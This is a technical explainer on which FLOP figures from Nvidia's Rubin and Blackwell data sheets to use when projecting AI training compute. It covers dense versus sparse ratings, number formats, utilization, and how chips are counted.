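# Which FLOP figure to count when projecting AI compute from chip specifications

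## What a chip's FLOP rating measures

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, most of which is matrix multiplication. Its maker rates its speed in floating-point operations per second, and forecasters multiply that rating by a count of chips to estimate how much computing the AI industry has or will have. The trouble is that one chip carries several ratings. The data sheet that Nvidia publishes for its Rubin GPU, the 2026 successor to Blackwell, has these rows among others:

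| Row | Footnote | One GPU (petaFLOP/s) | Rack of 72 GPUs (petaFLOP/s) | 100 MW site, 40,000 GPUs (exaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4 inference | sparse | 50 | 3,600 | 2,000 |
| NVFP4 training | dense | 35 | 2,520 | 1,400 |
| FP8/FP6 training | dense | 17.5 | 1,260 | 700 |
| FP16/BF16 | dense | 4 | 288 | 160 |

NVFP4, FP8 and BF16 are number formats of 4, 8 and 16 bits. A dense rating counts only the operations the chip performs, while a sparse rating also counts operations it skips because a number is zero. The rating in the top row is 12.5 times the one in the bottom row, for the same machines drawing the same power.

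The footnotes are easy to miss, which can lead to overcounting. When Nvidia previewed Rubin in March 2025, *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), a report from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, treated the 50 petaFLOPS rating as a dense figure. Eleven months later, the same firm's *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) put the dense figure at 35 petaFLOPS and described 50 as a ceiling that the chip approaches as its data contains more zeros. A spreadsheet that still lists 50 as the dense figure overstates it by 43%.

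### Operations and multiply-adds

A FLOP is one addition or one multiplication of floating-point numbers. It is an amount of work, and FLOP/s is a speed. Many authors write "FLOPs" for both, so readers often have to infer the meaning from context.

*Neural Network Quantization & Number Formats From First Principles* (Patel, 2024) uses GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as an example. One step in the model multiplies a 2,048 by 12,288 matrix by a 12,288 by 49,152 matrix. Each entry of the result is a sum of 12,288 products. In each clock cycle, the hardware multiplies one pair of numbers and adds the product to a running total that starts at zero. Chip makers count this combined step, called a fused multiply-add, as two FLOP because it contains one multiplication and one addition.

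The result has about 101 million entries, so the whole product takes 1.2 trillion multiply-adds, or 2.5 trillion FLOP. A Rubin GPU that sustained its 35 petaFLOP/s rate would finish it in about 70 microseconds. At the 4 petaFLOP/s rate, it would take about 620 microseconds. Some papers count a multiply-add as one operation, so their totals are half what a chip maker would report. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which sets out the rules for the research institute's widely used database of AI models, doubles such figures to match chip makers' counts.

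For each matrix multiplication in the forward pass through the model, training adds two in the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the model's weights, or parameters. The forward pass takes about two FLOP per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word), so training takes about six, which gives the usual rule of thumb: training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens. The rule counts only matrix multiplication, which is fair as a first estimate. JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of a guide to running large models, treats steps such as normalization as small enough to leave out.

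A chip's peak rating is calculated from its design. Course notes from the University of Washington give the calculation for the A100, Nvidia's 2020 chip. The A100 has 432 matrix units, each doing 256 multiply-adds (512 FLOP) per cycle, and runs at 1.41 billion cycles per second. Multiplying the number of units, the FLOP per cycle and the clock speed gives 312 teraFLOP/s, the figure Nvidia lists for 16-bit arithmetic.

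The same calculation gives Rubin's dense 4-bit figure. Chu and colleagues report that the chip has 224 processor blocks, each capable of 32,768 four-bit multiply-adds per cycle, and runs at 2.38 billion cycles per second. Counting each multiply-add as two operations gives 34.9 petaFLOP/s. The calculation leaves out memory speed, networking and software, so the rating is the speed the matrix units would reach if they never had to wait.

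### Number formats

A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. One bit holds the sign, several bits hold an exponent that sets the number's rough size, and the rest hold a fraction that sets its precision. The 32-bit format FP32 has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. BF16 also has 8 exponent bits but only 7 fraction bits, so it covers the same range as FP32 with much less precision. FP8 has two versions, one with 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits and the other with 5 and 2. The 4-bit format on Nvidia's chips has 2 exponent bits and 1 fraction bit.

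A chip storing the number 2.8 has to round it to the nearest value its number format can represent. BF16 has 128 steps between 2 and 4, so it stores 2.8 as about 2.797, an error of roughly 0.1%. FP8 with 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits has eight steps there, each 0.25 wide, so it stores 2.75, an error of roughly 2%. The 4-bit format has only two steps, each 1 wide, so it stores 3, an error of roughly 7%.

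At 4 bits, the loss of small values is a bigger problem than the coarse steps between values. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the only fifteen values the format can hold: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. Most weights in a neural network are close to zero, so nearly all of them would become zero if stored this way.

The remedy is a scaling factor that a small block of neighbouring values shares. In NVFP4, as Nvidia's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* defines it, each block has 16 values and one FP8 scale, and the chip recovers a value by multiplying its 4-bit code by the scale:

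x = x_q × s

For example, such a block might contain the weights 0.024, 0.011, −0.0045 and 0.0007. Without a scale, all four round to zero. With s = 0.004, their codes are 6, 3, −1 and 0, which the chip converts back to 0.024, 0.012, −0.004 and 0. Losing the smallest weight tends to be harmless because, as Patel points out, a value much smaller than its neighbours barely changes the sum they all contribute to.

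Block size matters because of outliers. If the whole matrix shared one scale and a single weight were 2.4, the scale would have to be 0.4, and the four weights above would all round to zero again. With blocks of 16, the outlier affects only its own block. A rival format, MXFP4, has blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scales, so it fits the data less closely. NVFP4 also applies one FP32 scale to the entire matrix, since FP8 scales have a limited range (0.004 is already close to the smallest number FP8 can hold). Each value takes up 4.5 bits, including its share of the block's scale.

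The format named on a data sheet is the format of the numbers being multiplied, and a training run also uses other formats. "FP8 training" means training with FP8 matrix multiplication. In the FP8 training recipe that Patel describes, the chip multiplies FP8 numbers but keeps the running total in a wider format, because thousands of small additions to a large total would otherwise be lost to rounding. The weight update generally stays in FP32 for the same reason.

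Numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits and less data movement. As a rough rule, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, halving the precision doubles a chip's throughput. Rubin's rating follows this rule from FP8 to NVFP4, but from BF16 to FP8 it increases by a factor of 4.4. Chu and colleagues attribute the larger increase to Nvidia doubling the width of the matrix units for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers while keeping the BF16 width the same as in Blackwell. A format's rating therefore depends on how much silicon Nvidia devoted to it, as well as on its bit length. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists Rubin at only 250 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers, a seventieth of its FP8 rate.

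### From rating to training compute

Forecasters get from chips to training runs with a simple identity:

training compute = number of chips × peak rating × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak rating that a real job achieves. Epoch AI puts it at 30–50% for large distributed runs, and assumes 30% when estimating the compute used for ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI reported about 2,500 V100-days of work. Epoch AI assumes a large company in 2020 would use the FP16 format, in which the V100 is rated at 125 teraFLOP/s. Multiplying 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds per day, 125 teraFLOP/s and 30% utilization gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

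A utilization figure can't be interpreted without the rating it refers to. Suppose, for illustration, that a training run gets 7 petaFLOP/s of useful work out of each Rubin GPU. That is 40% of the FP8 rating, 20% of the dense NVFP4 rating, 14% of the sparse NVFP4 rating and 175% of the BF16 rating. Each percentage gives 7 petaFLOP/s when multiplied by its own rating.

The error comes from mixing them. If 10,000 such GPUs run for 100 days, they do 6.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Applying 40% to the dense NVFP4 rating gives an estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while applying it to the sparse rating gives 1.7 × 10²⁷ and applying it to the BF16 rating gives 1.4 × 10²⁶.

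A forecaster also cannot assume that utilization stays the same when the number format changes, because the parts of the job that run outside the matrix units do not speed up with them. Patel and colleagues give cycle counts for attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others, on Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation before Blackwell). Attention needs matrix multiplications and also a function called softmax, which runs on separate hardware. In BF16, the softmax takes half as many cycles as the multiplications. In FP8, the multiplications take half as long as before but the softmax does not speed up, so each takes 1,536 cycles. If the chip does one after the other, doubling the rating makes the layer only 1.5 times faster, and the share of time that the matrix units are busy falls from 67% to 50%. Programmers can avoid some of this loss, but not all of it, by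 overlapping the two steps.

Power limits are another reason real jobs fall short of the peak. Rubin has default settings of 1,800 and 2,300 watts, and several large operators have run earlier GPUs below full power to get more work per watt.

This ambiguity existed before 4-bit chips. Epoch AI cites MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on one V100. Its developers did not report the precision or whether they used the chip's matrix units, and these omissions alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

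When a developer discloses enough about a model, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations from the model's size and training data, which requires no chip rating or guess about utilization. Whether or not it uses a chip's rating, it counts an operation on 4-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers. Forecasts of "training compute" in FLOP therefore rise when developers switch to a shorter format, even if they buy no new chips.

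### Packages and dies

The number of chips is also ambiguous, because a Blackwell or Rubin GPU is one package containing two compute dies, which are separate pieces of silicon. In March 2025 Nvidia decided to count dies, and named its coming Rubin rack, which has 72 packages, the NVL144. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* (2025) reported the company's explanation that "Blackwell was named wrong." By the launch in January 2026, Nvidia had gone back to counting packages and renamed the same rack the NVL72. Dion Harris, a senior director at Nvidia, told reporters that the company was "just being consistent" with how it had talked about Blackwell, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026).

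Nvidia then reused the old names for different systems. NVL144 now refers to a rack with 144 packages of Rubin Ultra, the next version of the chip (Patel, Xie and Nishball 2026, *Nvidia*). In 2025, NVL576 meant 144 packages of four dies each, but in 2026 it means eight racks of 72 packages each, which is four times as many packages.

Nvidia has counted each Blackwell chip as two GPUs in its sales figures. In late 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding China. Small print on the slide said that Blackwell has two GPUs per chip, so Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute estimates chip sales, reads the figure as 3 million packages. Epoch's own estimate, based on Nvidia's revenue and chip prices, is 2.54 million. That is about 15% below 3 million and less than half of 6 million, so the halving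 looks right.

The ratings on the Rubin data sheet are per package, since the rack's 3,600 petaFLOP/s divided by 72 packages is 50 petaFLOP/s each. Multiplying that figure by the number of dies doubles the forecast, because each package has two. A much smaller discrepancy exists among Blackwell products, where GPUs in GB200 and GB300 systems are rated about 10% higher than the standalone B200 and B300.

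### Which row describes training?

Even when chips are counted in packages and the utilization matches the rating, a forecaster still has to decide which row's rating to use for training compute. Nvidia's labels are a weak guide. Two of the four rows have "training" in their names, and their ratings differ by a factor of two. The BF16 row doesn't, although BF16 was long the usual format for training large models. Choosing BF16 over FP8 cuts the rating by more than three quarters.

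The label on the NVFP4 row means that the figure is dense, but it isn't evidence that developers train their models in 4 bits. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) shows that such training can work, reporting accuracy comparable to FP8 over runs of several trillion tokens. The right row to count depends on which formats developers use for their large runs and how much of each rating those runs achieve.

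## Dense and sparse ratings

Nvidia's headlines use Rubin's sparse rating of 50 petaFLOP/s, which is the easiest figure to rule out for training. The sparse rating counts skipped multiplications as work, which makes sense only if skipping them barely changes the result.

### 2:4 sparsity on a small matrix

A weight of zero adds nothing to a sum, so a chip can skip the zeros if it has their positions. Randomly scattered zeros are harder to skip because the hardware has to find them. 2:4 sparsity avoids this problem by using a fixed pattern in which at most two of every four neighbouring values are non-zero.

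Take a weight matrix with two rows of four weights, and multiply it by a column of four inputs: 1, 2, 3 and 1.

| Row | Original weights | After pruning | Stored values | Stored positions | Exact result | Pruned result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, −0.1, 0.05, −0.6 | 0.9, 0, 0, −0.6 | 0.9, −0.6 | 1, 4 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.7, −0.8, 0.1 | 0, 0.7, −0.8, 0 | 0.7, −0.8 | 2, 3 | −0.70 | −1.00 |

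The software first prunes the matrix by keeping the two weights furthest from zero in each group of four and setting the others to zero. It then stores only the weights it kept, along with a small field that records their positions. When the chip multiplies, it uses the positions to fetch the matching inputs, so row 1 becomes 0.9 × 1 − 0.6 × 1.

The original matrix takes eight multiply-adds, or 16 FLOP, and the pruned one takes four, or 8 FLOP. A matrix unit that does four multiply-adds per clock cycle needs two cycles for the original and one for the pruned version. The unit performs 8 FLOP per cycle in both cases, but the sparse rating counts 16 per cycle for the pruned one.

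Pruning also changes the answer. Row 1 is off by only 0.05 because the two discarded products, −0.2 and +0.15, nearly cancel. In row 2 both discarded products are positive, and the result is off by 43%.

Sparsity reduces memory by less than it reduces arithmetic, because the positions of the surviving weights must also be stored. Each position is one of four slots, so it takes two bits to record. A group of four 16-bit weights therefore shrinks from 64 bits to 36, but a group of four 4-bit weights shrinks only from 16 bits to 12.

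### Sparse figures since the A100

Nvidia introduced 2:4 sparsity in 2020 with Ampere, the architecture of the A100. The A100's data sheet gave two speeds for 16-bit arithmetic, 312 teraFLOP/s without sparsity and 624 with it. For the H100, Nvidia printed the sparse figures in the main table (3,958 teraFLOP/s in FP8, for example) and stated in a footnote that the dense figures were half as large. Blackwell's launch figure of 20 petaFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic was also sparse. Dividing the sparse figure by two gives the dense rating for each of these chips.

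Few programmers used the feature. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) write in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that Nvidia shipped it "and nobody used it, because it meant pruning the model and retraining". Chu and colleagues call adoption minimal, especially in the shorter formats, where forcing half the values to zero reduced accuracy. Both accounts come from the same firm, SemiAnalysis, and neither includes a count of users.

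Nvidia and AMD have also made design choices that would have been unlikely if large customers depended on sparse arithmetic. When Nvidia upgraded Blackwell for its GB300 systems, it raised the dense 4-bit rating by 50% and left the sparse rating unchanged. AMD went further with its MI355X, dropping sparsity for its block-scaled 8-, 6- and 4-bit formats to save silicon area.

### Why training seldom benefits

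Pruning suits a finished model because its weights no longer change. During training, every step adjusts the weights, and a weight that is close to zero early in the run may need to be large later. If the software fixes which weights to prune at the start, those weights stay at zero for the whole run. The software can instead keep a full copy of the weights and update its selection as they change, but then it has to repeat the selection and compression throughout the run.

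The speedup would also be limited even if pruning didn't reduce accuracy. The backward pass adds two multiplications for each layer. One multiplies the layer's inputs by the error signal to work out how to change each weight. Pruning the weights doesn't speed this up, because the calculation doesn't use the weight matrix. The other passes the error to the layer below by multiplying the error signal by the transposed weight matrix, in which rows become columns. Transposing the matrix can break the 2:4 pattern. For example, if four neighbouring rows each keep their first weight, every row can still follow the pattern, but those four weights end up next to each other in one row of the transposed matrix, where the pattern allows only two in each group of four.

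If only the forward pass runs at double speed, three units of training work take 2.5 units of time, and training is 1.2 times faster. If the software finds a sparsity pattern that works in both the forward and backward passes, the same work takes two units of time, and training is 1.5 times faster. Both speedups are smaller than the factor of two implied by the sparse ratings of the A100 and H100.

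The more practical route is to train the model densely, prune it, and then train it further to recover the lost accuracy. This can be worthwhile for a model with many users, since pruning saves compute every time someone runs it. But the retraining that put developers off using sparsity for inference adds training compute, so it is hard to see how a forecaster could use the sparse rating to describe a training run.

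The case would change if someone trained a large model with sparse arithmetic from the start and reached the same quality in less time on the same chips. Nvidia has recently hinted at something like this for Rubin, but it was describing a rather different form of sparsity.

### Adaptive compression in Rubin

On Rubin, Nvidia moved the pruning from the weights to the activations, the intermediate values that a model computes from each input. Activations differ for every input, so nobody can prune them in advance. Rubin prunes them during the computation, and the developer doesn't have to retrain the model.

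Nvidia explained the method in July 2026 using attention as its example. For each token, a model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the queries by the keys to get a score for every pair of tokens. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and a second multiplication uses those weights to average the values.

Rubin computes all the scores densely. As it loads them from the small memory beside the matrix units, it compresses them to 2:4 form, keeping two scores in each group of four and recording their positions. Softmax and the multiplication by the values then use only the scores that were kept. The output is an ordinary dense matrix, so the rest of the model doesn't need to change.

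How much weight this discards depends on the scores. If one token in a four-token text has scores of 4, 1, 3 and 0, softmax turns them into weights of 70%, 3%, 26% and 1%. A chip that keeps only the two largest discards 5% of the total weight, and the remaining two become 73% and 27%. If the scores are instead 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7, the dense weights range from 29% down to 21%, and keeping the two largest discards 45% of the total.

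In a long text, most tokens have almost no bearing on any given token, so the first case should be more common. The fixed groups are still a weakness. If three important tokens fall in the same group of four, as the pieces of an unusual name might, one of them must be dropped, even when the next group contains no important tokens.

In February 2026, Chu and colleagues described this feature as eliminating zeros from the data "without zeroing out non-zero values", which would make it lossless and automatic. But they added that many engineers were sceptical and that the 50 petaFLOP/s figure could turn out to be pure marketing. Five months later, Ibarra and colleagues described a chip that keeps two values in every four and zeroes the rest. They pointed out that Nvidia had published no accuracy data and that discarding half the attention scores "is not obviously free".

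The first outside benchmarks of a Rubin rack did not appear to use the sparse mode either. The cloud company CoreWeave ran them with the language model DeepSeek R1 on a pre-production rack, so they are weak evidence about what operators will do once the software matures.

According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Nvidia said at the Hot Chips chip design conference in August 2026 that the sparse mode works throughout the transformer block, including the feed-forward layers as well as attention, and that most models need no changes or fine-tuning. Operators turn it on by setting a flag in the inference software. Without the flag, the chip's peak is 35 petaFLOP/s.

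According to Nvidia, sparsity makes the later stages of attention about twice as fast. The first multiplication, of queries by keys, stays dense and takes as many operations as the multiplication by the values. Ignoring softmax, doubling the speed of only the second multiplication makes attention 1.33 times faster overall.

One of the talk's two pieces of accuracy evidence was a pair of images that Qwen-Image produced from the same prompt, one with dense BF16 arithmetic and the other with sparse NVFP4. ServeTheHome's reporter found them essentially identical but noted that this was a single handpicked example. The comparison changes both the number format and the sparsity, so it can't separate their effects. A portrait that looks right is also weak evidence of accuracy on tasks where one wrong token spoils the answer.

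The other was a slide of benchmark scores on which the sparse results tracked the dense ones. This is better evidence, since benchmarks cover many questions, but Nvidia ran the tests and picked the benchmarks, and the models had already finished training. The slide supports using the sparse mode for at least some inference work, but it does not show that a model would train equally well on gradients computed with half the activations discarded.

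Nvidia said very little about training in its talk. One slide paired structured sparsity with "accuracy-preserving compression for both training and inference", in ServeTheHome's paraphrase. The July account of the architecture presents compression as a way to speed up inference, and Nvidia marks both of Rubin's "training" ratings as dense on the current data sheet. If the company had a sparse training method ready for customers, it would have had good reason to print a larger number there.

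Rubin's first results on MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark that measures how long systems take to train models to a set accuracy, don't point to sparsity either. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports up to twice the performance per GPU of GB300 systems and does not mention sparsity. Rubin's dense NVFP4 rating is 2.3 times that of the GB300, which is enough to account for the gain.

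### Halving no longer works

Many forecasters learned to halve a sparse rating to get the dense one, and for the A100 and the H100 they were right. For 4-bit arithmetic, the rule had already failed before Rubin:

| GPU | Dense NVFP4 (petaFLOP/s) | Sparse NVFP4 (petaFLOP/s) | Sparse ÷ dense | Half the sparse figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, GB200 | 10 | 20 | 2.00 | 10 |
| Blackwell, GB300 | 15 | 20 | 1.33 | 10 |
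| Rubin | 35 | 50 | 1.43 | 25 |

Halving the headline rating to estimate dense throughput understates the GB300 by a third and Rubin by 29%. It also distorts growth estimates by making the GB300 look no faster than the GB200 in dense 4-bit work.

It isn't clear why Rubin's sparse rating is 50 petaFLOP/s. Ibarra and colleagues describe the sparse multiplication as running at twice the dense rate, and twice the dense rating of 35 is 70. The sparse rating may be based on a mixture. If 60% of the operations ran at double speed and the rest ran densely, the average rate would be 50 petaFLOP/s. This is only a guess, because the data sheet gives no derivation. A forecaster should look up the dense rating rather than compute it from the sparse one.

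In September 2025, Nvidia had not published a dense rating for its Rubin chips. It had given 50 petaFLOP/s for Rubin "inference" and had just announced the Rubin CPX, a companion chip rated at 30 petaFLOP/s. The CPX was meant for prefill, the stage in which a model reads the user's prompt before it starts to answer. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic and little memory bandwidth, so Nvidia used cheaper memory instead of high-bandwidth memory. One planned rack would hold 72 Rubin packages and 144 CPX chips.

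Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the compute behind large training runs, wanted to know how much that rack could add to pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. He took the 50 to be sparse, reasoned that the dense figure had always been half as large, and arrived at 25 petaFLOP/s. The same step gave 15 for the CPX. His total for the rack was:

72 × 25 + 144 × 15 = 3,960 petaFLOP/s

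This is about 4 exaFLOP/s. The 8 exaFLOP/s that Nvidia advertised for the same rack confirms only that 50 and 30 petaFLOP/s were the figures behind its total, since 72 × 50 + 144 × 30 is 7,920 petaFLOP/s. It seemed to support his estimate, but the total would be the same whatever the ratio of sparse to dense performance.

SemiAnalysis had treated Rubin's 50 petaFLOP/s as a dense figure that March, but its article *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) used a sparse-to-dense ratio of 3:2. It put the dense ratings at 33.3 petaFLOP/s for Rubin and 20 for the CPX, which brings the rack to 5.3 exaFLOP/s. Nesov noticed the discrepancy, traced it to the ratio, and used 3:2 for the CPX in his later calculations.

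In January 2026 Nvidia gave the dense figure for Rubin as 35, so the 3:2 estimate was 5% too low and the 2:1 estimate was 29% too low. Nesov had reasoned sensibly from past chips, but the GB300, whose dense figure of 15 he cited in the same analysis, already had a sparse rating well below double that.

The other half of the estimate didn't hold up either, because Nvidia shelved the CPX. At the company's GTC conference in March 2026, vice president Ian Buck told reporters that "we've pulled CPX" to concentrate on the LPU, a chip that speeds up the stage where a model writes its answer. Buck still thought the CPX was a good idea and said Nvidia would consider it for the next generation, according to the transcript in Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026). ServeTheHome observed that Nvidia had never officially announced that the chip was cancelled. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap,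 Replaced by Groq LPUs* suggests that something similar may arrive in 2028 with Feynman, a later generation of Nvidia chips. None of the five racks Nvidia now lists for the Vera Rubin platform is built around the CPX.

The missing CPX chips matter more than the ratio, because they supplied 55% of the dense compute in Nesov's rack. Without them, and with the correct figure of 35 petaFLOP/s for Rubin, a Rubin rack has a dense rating of 2.52 exaFLOP/s, 36% less than he projected. The gap would be larger if his estimate for Rubin had not been too low. Forecasts from late 2025 that refer to a "Rubin NVL144 CPX" rack need the same correction before reuse.

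### The "5x Blackwell" comparison

At the January 2026 launch, Nvidia also claimed that Rubin had up to five times Blackwell's inference performance. Kyle Aubrey, a director of technical marketing at Nvidia, gave the figures behind the claim in a table in his article on the platform. The table lists Blackwell at 10 petaFLOP/s for both inference and training, and Rubin at 50 for inference and 35 for training. The footnote to the 50 reads only "Transformer Engine compute", which refers to the part of the chip that handles the compression.

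Both Blackwell figures are dense. The 5x comes from dividing a sparse 50 by a dense 10. The sparse-to-sparse ratio is 50 ÷ 20, or 2.5, and the dense-to-dense ratio is 35 ÷ 10, or 3.5. Against the GB300, the more recent Blackwell product, the sparse ratio is still 2.5 but the dense ratio drops to 2.3.

The larger multiple spread quickly. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reported five times the inference performance on launch day. In October 2026, vLLM, the project behind a widely used program for running language models, still advertised "5x the NVFP4 FLOPS" of the GB200 in a post co-written with Nvidia.

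Nvidia's comparison of 10 for Blackwell with 50 for Rubin can be defended as a comparison of usable speeds. Hardly anyone used sparsity on Blackwell, so 10 better reflects what its users could get. Rubin users could get 50 if its sparse mode preserves accuracy without retraining, customers turn it on, and their workloads contain enough values that can be skipped. There is still little evidence for the last two conditions.

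Even if the argument holds for inference, it doesn't carry over to training, where Nvidia claims only the dense gain. Nvidia describes Rubin's 35 petaFLOP/s of training compute as a 3.5x increase over Blackwell, so a forecaster who multiplies Blackwell's training compute by five would overstate Nvidia's own figure by 43%. That figure also assumes that developers train in 4 bits, which they may not do.

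## How ratings in each number format have grown

The three dense ratings have grown at very different rates. The table gives them per GPU, in petaFLOP/s, for the H100, the two Blackwell products that Nvidia sells in racks, and Rubin. The last three columns show Rubin's rating as a multiple of each older chip's.

| Format | H100 | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin | Rubin ÷ H100 | Rubin ÷ GB200 | Rubin ÷ GB300 |
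|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.99 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| FP8 | 1.98 | 5 | 5 | 17.5 | 8.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| NVFP4 | none | 10 | 15 | 35 | – | 3.5 | 2.3 |

From the H100 to the GB200, the BF16 and FP8 ratings both grew by a factor of 2.5, so the choice between them made no difference. From the GB300 to Rubin, the rating grew by a factor of 1.6, 2.3 or 3.5, depending on the format. FP8 grew the most because part of the 4-bit gain had already come with the GB300 a year earlier.

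Nvidia's publicity sometimes compares chips using ratings in different number formats. In its 2025 article on Blackwell Ultra, the GPU inside GB300 systems, Nvidia claims 7.5 times the NVFP4 performance of the H100, which has no NVFP4 mode. Nvidia divided Blackwell Ultra's 15 petaFLOP/s in NVFP4 by the H100's 2 petaFLOP/s in FP8. Blackwell Ultra's FP8 rating is 2.5 times the H100's, and the remaining factor of three comes from the change of format.

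### Getting dense ratings from Nvidia's pages

Unlike Rubin's figures, Blackwell's require some arithmetic. For a rack of 72 GPUs, Nvidia's GB200 page lists 1,440 sparse and 720 dense petaFLOP/s in NVFP4, but only sparse figures for FP8 and BF16, 720 and 360 petaFLOP/s. The dense ratings per GPU are therefore 720 ÷ 72 ÷ 2 = 5 petaFLOP/s in FP8 and 360 ÷ 72 ÷ 2 = 2.5 petaFLOP/s in BF16. Nvidia's GB300 page lists the same FP8 and BF16 figures, and 1,080 dense petaFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, or 15 per GPU.

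Another Nvidia page, for the DGX version of the GB300 rack, labels the same 720 petaFLOP/s in FP8 "without sparsity", almost certainly by mistake. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra article gives the chip 5 petaFLOP/s dense and 10 sparse in FP8, and Nvidia's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* puts its dense NVFP4 throughput at three times its FP8 throughput, which fits a dense FP8 rating of 5, not 10. If the label were right, Rubin's FP8 gain would be 1.75 times instead of 3.5. A preliminary Rubin table on Nvidia's Italian site could mislead readers in a similar way. It implies 34 petaFLOP/s per GPU in FP8 and 8 in BF16, about double the dense ratings Nvidia now gives.

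*Delta-Matching* (Tang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on 8-bit training, cites Nvidia for the H100's dense peaks of 989 teraFLOP/s in BF16 and 1,979 teraFLOP/s in FP8.

The standalone B200 has lower ratings than those in the GB200 column. Nvidia lists eight B200s at 72 dense petaFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, or 9 each, and AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* lists each at 4.5 in FP8 and 2.25 in BF16. Using GB200 ratings for a fleet of B200s overstates the fleet's rated compute by 11%. Lower power is the likely reason for the gap, since AnandTech lists the B200 at 1,000 watts and Nvidia allows Blackwell GPUs up to 1,200, but Nvidia's pages don't give a cause.

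### Why halving the bits used to double the speed

Until the GB300, Nvidia's ratings doubled each time the width of the number format halved. The H100 runs FP8 at twice its BF16 rate. The GB200 does too, and its rate doubles again at 4 bits.

The shape of a matrix multiplication helps to explain why the factor was two. Each entry of the result is the sum of K products (K is 12,288 in the GPT-3 example), and the hardware works through them in slices, one per clock cycle. Suppose a matrix unit can read 256 bits of a row in each cycle. Those bits hold 16 numbers in BF16, 32 in FP8 or 64 in a 4-bit format. The unit reads the same amount of data and keeps the same number of running totals in each case, but halving the bits per number lets it do twice as many multiply-adds.

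The slice sizes below fit both the ratings and what Nvidia and SemiAnalysis have disclosed. Ibarra and colleagues report the two 4-bit sizes, 96 and 128. The other sizes are inferences from the ratios between ratings.

| GPU | BF16 slice | FP8 slice | 4-bit slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| GB300 | 16 | 32 | 96 |
| Rubin | 16 | 64 | 128 |

The GB300 was the first chip to break the rule. Its 4-bit slice is 96, three times its FP8 slice, so NVFP4 runs at three times the FP8 rate. Ibarra and colleagues call the 4-bit instruction "awkward", presumably because most matrix dimensions are powers of two and 96 is not.

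On Rubin, the NVFP4 rating is again twice the FP8 rating, but the FP8 rating is no longer twice the BF16 rating, because Nvidia widened the matrix units only for the shorter formats. Nvidia says it doubled their width along the K dimension, so a multiplication that takes four passes on Blackwell takes two on Rubin.

The wider slices explain only part of the gain over the GB300. Rubin has 224 processor blocks, 1.4 times as many as the 160 in a full Blackwell Ultra. Its clock also appears to run about 1.25 times as fast, if the GB300's rating is based on all 160 blocks. Together these should raise the rating by a factor of 1.75 in every format. The wider slices multiply that by 2 in FP8, for a total of 3.5, and by 128 ÷ 96 in NVFP4, for a total of 2.3. The BF16 rating rose by a factor of only 1.6. A lower clock in BF16 or conservative rounding could account for the difference, but Nvidia hasn't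 explained it.

### Silicon for short formats

Nvidia hasn't said why it left BF16 alone, but multiplier size is a plausible reason. A binary multiplier multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adds up the results, as in long multiplication. BF16 numbers have eight significant digits (seven stored and one implied), so one multiplication takes 64 digit products. FP8 numbers with three fraction bits have four significant digits and take 16. The 4-bit format has two and takes 4.

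Multiplying these by the slice sizes gives a crude measure of the multiplier area each format needs. On the GB200, BF16 needs 16 × 64 = 1,024 digit products per slice, FP8 needs 512 and NVFP4 needs 256. On Rubin, they need 1,024, 1,024 and 512. So Nvidia could double the FP8 rate within the multiplier area that BF16 already needed, while doubling the BF16 rate would have required twice that area. This is an inference that ignores the circuits for exponents, additions and data movement, which shrink less than the multipliers do at lower precision.

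There is firmer evidence that Nvidia has been moving silicon from other arithmetic to short floating-point formats. The GB200 and GB300 use the same manufacturing process and the same 208 billion transistors. From the GB200 to the GB300, the rack's dense 4-bit rating rose by half, while its rating for 8-bit integers fell from 720 to 24 quadrillion operations per second and its rating for FP64, the 64-bit format that scientists use, fell from 2,880 to 100 teraFLOP/s. These cuts, each about thirtyfold, made at least part of the 4-bit gain possible.

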